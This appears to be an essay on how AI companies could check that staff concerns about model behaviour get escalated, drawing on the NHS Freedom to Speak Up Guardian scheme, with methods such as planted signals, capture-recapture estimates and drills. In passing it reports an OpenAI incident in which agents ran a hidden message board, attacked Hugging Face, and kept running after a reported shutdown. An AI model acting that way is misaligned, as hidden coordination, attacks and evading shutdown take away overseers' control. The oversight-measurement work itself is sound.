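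The guardians grew out of failures of care at hospitals in Mid Staffordshire. In *Developing a network of Freedom to Speak Up Guardians*, Hughes (2021) describes "an atmosphere of fear and futility" there, with staff afraid to speak up and doubtful that anyone would deal with their concerns. After a 2015 review by the lawyer Sir Robert Francis, the NHS introduced a guardian in every trust (a public body that runs hospitals or other health services) from October 2016. Hughes led the network as National Guardian.

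A guardian listens in confidence to workers who can't or don't want to go to their manager, presses for a timely response, and makes sure the worker hears the result. In March 2026 there were 1,519 guardians in 820 organisations, including hospices and private providers, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026). Only 417 worked in trusts. Some trusts also have champions who direct colleagues to the guardian. Royal Wolverhampton has 16 champions for more than 17,000 staff, about one for every 1,060.

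The National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026) gives these figures for the first year and the last two:

| | 2017/18 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 7,087 | 38,158 | 37,770 |
| Raised anonymously | 17.7% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| About patient safety or quality | 32.0% | 17.8% | 17.5% |
| Worker reported suffering for speaking up | 5.1% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Inappropriate attitudes or behaviour was the largest category in 2025/26, at 41% of cases. Guardians therefore spend much of their time on how colleagues treat one another, although the scheme began in response to harm to patients.

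### What the guardians had to work with

The most detailed study of the scheme is by Jones, Maben and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians'*. They interviewed 87 guardians by telephone, then studied six trusts through 109 more interviews and about 240 hours of observation.

Of the 87 guardians, 44 had a day a week or less for the role, and only 11 did it full-time. Fifty-nine also had another job, such as nursing or personnel work. Trusts had badly underestimated the demand. Senior managers told one guardian to expect one or two concerns a year, but the actual number was much higher. A new director of nursing learned on her second day that she was the guardian, and got no time for it.

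Some guardians coped by working unpaid hours or neglecting their other job. Others avoided publicizing the role. One with no allotted time had "made no effort to advertise the role" because they would have no time to deal with the concerns that followed. Many answered individual concerns but never looked for patterns across them, although looking for patterns is the work most likely to reveal a problem that seems minor in each case.

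Guardians also lacked money, private rooms and emotional support. One decided to resign shortly after standing outside in the rain, listening to somebody's concern. Another said they would have left a year earlier without the therapist their trust provided. Jones and colleagues recommend that trusts consider a full-time post, a budget, a private space, psychological support and a standard national system for recording concerns. A team of ten engineers wouldn't need a full-time role holder, but the guardians' experience is a good reason to set aside fixed hours for the role.

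Holding a second job also had advantages. Guardians who were also clinicians had more credibility on clinical concerns, and one guardian who also received incident reports could spot departments with several kinds of trouble at once. A role holder whose other job is testing models should have the same advantage.

Guardians rated their own performance surprisingly highly. Of the 44 who had a day a week or less for the role, 24 said they fully or mostly met its requirements. Jones and colleagues doubt these ratings, partly because some guardians may have been reluctant to admit they fell short. An AI company that asked its role holders how they were doing would probably get similar answers.

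The interviews come from the scheme's early years. Trusts have since appointed more full-time guardians, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up annual data report published* (2025). But many guardians surveyed in summer 2025 still lacked enough protected time and wanted stronger authority to challenge poor practice, according to the Office's *Nine out of ten guardians would recommend role to others* (2025).

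None of this shows whether guardians have made patients safer. The NHS introduced them in every trust, which left no similar trusts without guardians for comparison. Jones and colleagues also found that the role varied too much between trusts to compare guardians' performance fairly. They reviewed 34 earlier studies of ways to help health workers speak up, and few had measured what staff did in real clinical work. In one of those studies, a forum for raising safety concerns succeeded at only seven of 25 sites, those where the doctor or manager in charge encouraged discussion.

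### The end of the national office

In July 2025, Penny Dash's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* recommended that health providers take over the responsibilities of the National Guardian's Office. The office closed on June 30, 2026. The guardians remain, and the standard NHS contract for 2026/27 still requires them.

NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* sets out the new arrangements. NHS England, the body that runs the health service, now supports the guardians' networks, hosts their basic training and collects the data. Trusts are responsible for ensuring that their guardians complete the training and that staff can find them. The health regulator will check trusts' arrangements during its inspections. The national office's separate reviews of speaking up have stopped. Many of the people NHS England consulted felt the reviews hadn't yet had the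 intended effect.

The Health Service Journal (2026) reported in April that experts had warned the transfer would have a "chilling effect" on staff who want to speak up. Some of those consulted thought guardians might hesitate to take a problem to NHS England because it is also a regulator. It is too early to know whether they were right, and the case data may not be enough to tell. NHS England has paused national collection from private providers and primary care such as GP surgeries. Organisations other than trusts supplied 11% of cases in 2025/26, so the next total could fall simply because many of them are no longer counted.

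### What differs in an AI company

A guardian may be responsible for thousands of people, most of whom they never meet, while a role holder works with one team. Guardians also depend heavily on confidentiality because many of their cases involve a named colleague or manager. An engineer who reports an odd log may not mind who knows, though that could change if the report threatens a launch.

The evidence also lasts longer in an AI company than in a hospital. If a nurse notices something wrong and tells nobody, there may be no record of it. An AI company can keep the logs of its agents' work, and someone else can read them months later to see what the role holders missed.

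An AI company has far fewer cases than the NHS, which can learn something about trends from 37,000 cases a year. A company with 40 role holders might have a few dozen serious concerns, so two or three unusual ones could change any percentage a lot.

### Why a count of reports misleads

The number of reports depends on how many problems there are and what share of them people report. Suppose a company has 100 problems in a year and staff report 20% of them, which makes 20 reports. The next year it has 50 problems, but staff trust the role holders more and report 60%. The number of reports rises to 30, even though the company has become safer and more open. The same rise could happen if trust didn't change and staff still reported 20%, but the number of problems grew to 150.

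Access to the role holder matters as much as trust. One guardian interviewed by Jones and colleagues realised that hospital porters had no computers and were missing emails about the role. The guardian made a poster, and porters began to raise concerns. Another guardian heard no concerns from doctors until they started going to junior doctors' meetings. In both cases, the lack of reports hadn't shown whether the group had problems. An AI team that never escalates anything may be careful, or it may not know who its role holder is, so it is worth visiting.

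The total also depends on what the person counting considers a report. National guidance told guardians to count each person separately, even when several raised the same issue, but one guardian counted ten or twelve people with the same concern as one case. Others left out conversations in corridors or anything they passed to another department. They wanted to keep trivial matters from dominating the figures, but it can be hard to tell what is trivial. For example, a guardian who looked into a report of a broken shredder found confidential papers lying around the room.

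The fivefold rise in NHS cases since 2017/18 could therefore reflect more problems, more trust, better access or simply more guardians, of whom there were only about 200 in 2017. Surveys suggest that trust has recently been falling. In the 2025 staff survey, 71.1% of NHS staff felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55.5% were confident that their organisation would address them, according to the National Guardian's Office. The overall score for speaking up was the lowest in five years, while guardians were receiving a near-record number of cases.

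### Measuring what happens to a concern

The most useful measure is probably the time between someone first seeing a problem and someone with authority deciding what to do about it. It has to be counted from the first observation, not from a formal report. In OpenAI's case, about six weeks passed between the first known sighting of the agents' message board and the attack on Hugging Face, and there might never have been a formal report to count from.

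Concerns that are still open have to count as well. If recipients decide nine concerns in two days each and leave a tenth open for 40 days, the average for decided concerns is two days because it leaves out the tenth. A company should also track how many concerns have been open for more than a week. Managers could still make the figures look better by recording a later date for the observation, which a reviewer can check against the log, or by quickly closing every concern with "no action".

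To catch hasty closures, the company can measure the share of reports answered with reasons. Managers can give stock reasons, so someone outside the project should read a random sample of replies and judge whether each one deals with the concern. The person who raised the concern can also say whether the answer made sense.

NHS guardians ask people whether they would speak up again. The share answering yes fell from 85.3% in 2019/20 to 75.9% in 2025/26, according to the National Guardian's Office. The share answering no barely changed, at about 3%, while "I don't know" more than doubled to 14.3%. This looks more like growing doubt than regret. But guardians received only 10,387 responses in a year with 37,770 cases, and people who had a bad experience may be either less or more likely to answer. A guardian or other role holder who chooses whom to ask can also leave out unhappy people, so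 someone else should send the question to everyone.

How the company treats people after they report is harder to measure. In 2.9% of NHS cases in 2025/26, workers said they had suffered for speaking up, but that figure can't capture a promotion they lose a year later. An AI company could compare the pay, promotions and departures of people who raised concerns with those of similar colleagues over two years. It would need to be cautious with small numbers. If 10% of engineers leave in a normal year, about four out of 40 who raised concerns would leave anyway. Even if eight left, there would be about a 4% chance of eight or more leaving by luck alone. A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed. Managers can also hide retaliation by calling it a reorganisation, so someone outside the team should interview people who raised a concern and then moved or left.

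None of these measures covers people who stayed silent. An anonymous survey can ask engineers whether, in the past three months, they have seen a model do something they thought someone should look at, and whether they told anyone. If 50 out of 200 saw something and 20 of those 50 told nobody, 40% of those with a concern kept it to themselves. This is more informative than asking whether they would feel safe speaking up, because people may be wrong about what they would do. The survey misses problems that nobody recognised. Managers can also bias it by hinting at the answers they want, or by running it in teams so small that everyone can guess who wrote what.

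### Estimating how many problems nobody found

A company can estimate the total number of problems, including the unseen ones, by having two groups search for them separately. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose a company's role holders found 40 real problems last year. Independent reviewers read the logs from the same period without seeing the role holders' list and found 30. A third person compared the lists and found 12 problems on both.

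The role holders had found 12 of the reviewers' 30 problems, or 40%. If those 30 are a fair sample of all the problems, the role holders found about 40% of the total. Their 40 problems are then 40% of about 100:

40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two groups found 58 different problems between them (40 + 30 − 12), which leaves about 42 that neither found. The estimate is rough even if the method works perfectly. A standard approximation puts the total between about 65 and 130.

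The calculation assumes that the two groups find problems independently, so reviewers are no more likely to find a problem the role holders found than one they missed. This assumption usually fails because both groups find the obvious problems. The overlap is then too large and the estimated total too low, so the role holders look better than they are. If another 50 problems left no trace in any log, neither group could find them, and the estimate would still be 100 when the true total was 150. The estimate would also be too low if both groups relied on the same automated monitor to decide which logs to read.

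The estimate can also be too high. If the reviewers mostly read logs from teams where the role holders found little, the overlap will be too small. Careless matching also reduces the overlap. If the third person fails to match three of the 12 shared problems because the two groups described them differently, the estimate rises to about 133.

A company could inflate its result by letting the reviewers see the role holders' list first. The reviewers might then find 24 of the problems on that list instead of 12. The estimated total would fall to 50, and the role holders would appear to have found 80% of the problems. A company publishing such an estimate should therefore say who chose the logs and what the reviewers knew beforehand.

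### Planted signals

A company can also plant a known number of problems. Airports do this with software that adds the image of a weapon to the scan of an ordinary bag to see whether the screener notices. An AI company could add a made-up message between agents to a test log and see whether anyone reports it to the right person.

Suppose the company plants ten signals and the role holders catch all ten. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they never miss anything. If they miss a share *p* of such signals, the chance that they catch ten in a row is (1 − *p*)^10. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would give a perfect score only 5% of the time:

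(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

Role holders who miss a quarter of all signals could still get a perfect score with a little luck. The company needs many more signals to rule this out.

| Signals planted, all caught | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the role holders had missed one of the ten, the limit would be about 39%. A company with 40 role holders could plant 59 signals in a year without burdening anyone much, since most would get only one or two. But the result would describe the role holders as a group, so one careless person could go unnoticed.

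The limit also applies only to problems like the planted ones. An employee who invents signals will tend to make them recognisably wrong, whereas a note about a real problem may look like ordinary work. Basing some signals on real incidents that people at first dismissed would help.

Role holders can get a perfect score by escalating everything, so the company should also plant some odd but harmless entries and count the false alarms. Managers can game the test by choosing easy signals or by letting people know when to expect them. Staff should know that the company plants signals, but not when. One employee should keep a list of them, so that nobody stops an expensive training run over an invented message. If real concerns are rare, recipients may start to assume that every report is a test, so the company should not plant signals too often.

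Testing people besides the role holder is also worthwhile. Suppose engineers mention 80% of the oddities they see, role holders pass on 90% of those, and recipients deal properly with 90% of what they get. Then only about 65% of the oddities get a proper response (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the company planted signals only where role holders would see them, it would measure the role holders' 90% but miss the larger loss, the 20% of oddities that engineers don't mention.

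Planted signals would also allow a comparison the NHS never made, between groups with and without a role holder. A company with 40 teams could pick 20 at random to get role holders first, then plant a similar signal in each of the 40. Suppose recipients hear about the signal from 16 of the 20 teams with a role holder and from eight of the other 20. If the role made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 2% of the time. The remaining teams could get role holders a few months later, so the delay would do little harm.

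### Drills

A drill tests whether people can carry out a response, while a planted signal tests whether they notice that one is needed. A drill might start with a phone call at 2 a.m. on a Sunday about a practice run that has supposedly reached the internet. Observers would record how long someone takes to answer, whether the deputy knows what to do if nobody answers, how long the decision takes, and whether the run stops. The last check is easy to skip, but a model can still be running after staff have reported a shutdown, as OpenAI found in July 2026.

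Drills are good for finding practical faults, such as an outdated phone number or a missing permission. They show much less about judgement, because everyone knows from the start that there is an emergency. They also can't reproduce the reluctance to stop a colleague's real experiment a week before a launch.

A company can make its drills look good by announcing them, putting its best staff on duty or repeating the same scenario until everyone knows it. Someone outside the team should pick the time and the scenario. Punishing people for a bad result would be a mistake, because the next drill would then be an easy one.

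### Outside assessment of safety culture

Numbers don't always show why people hold back, but an experienced outsider may find out by talking to them. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose in *Affirmative safety* that developers of high-risk AI show evidence of a good safety culture, for example by scoring well enough in an independent assessment.

Their model comes from nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends teams of international experts to nuclear plants, where they watch people work, read documents, interview and survey staff, and examine past decisions. They look at how committed the leaders are, how people report risks, whether employees understand those risks, and what resources go to safety.

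An assessor at an AI company could choose ten past concerns at random and follow each one from the log to the final decision. They could also ask executives and junior engineers separately what happens when someone wants to stop a test. If the answers differ, the executives are probably wrong. Assessors should review dismissed concerns as well as those that led to action, since bad judgement is more likely in the dismissals.

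Wasil and colleagues describe the nuclear assessments only briefly and give no evidence on how well they predict accidents. A pass mark would also give companies a reason to coach their staff before a visit or steer assessors towards friendly teams. The assessors should choose the interviewees themselves and include some former staff. Even a good assessment needs someone to act on it, as the lukewarm opinions of reviews by the National Guardian's Office suggest.

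### What AI companies have published

AI companies publish little that shows whether concerns get a good answer. Microsoft reports how many sensitive uses its employees submit and how many people attend its training. Anthropic has disclosed a few occasions when it didn't follow its own safety policy. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident has enough dates for an outsider to work out how long the early warnings went unheeded, but it covers only one incident, and OpenAI wrote it because the warnings had failed. These disclosures don't include typical response times, the results of planted signals, or a survey of concerns that staff kept to themselves.

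Directors already receive quarterly updates on staff reports under California's law and Anthropic's own policy, and these should contain some of the data needed. Companies could use it to publish a short table of how many concerns staff raised, how long the answers took and how many led to a change, without identifying anyone. Outsiders could then see how concerns are handled, which scores for written safety frameworks can't show.

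The company would also need to publish its definitions. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their safety commitments between versions without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell this from a sensible revision unless the company keeps a record of changes. Similarly, if a company's response times fell by half, readers would need to know whether it was answering faster or had started measuring from a later point.
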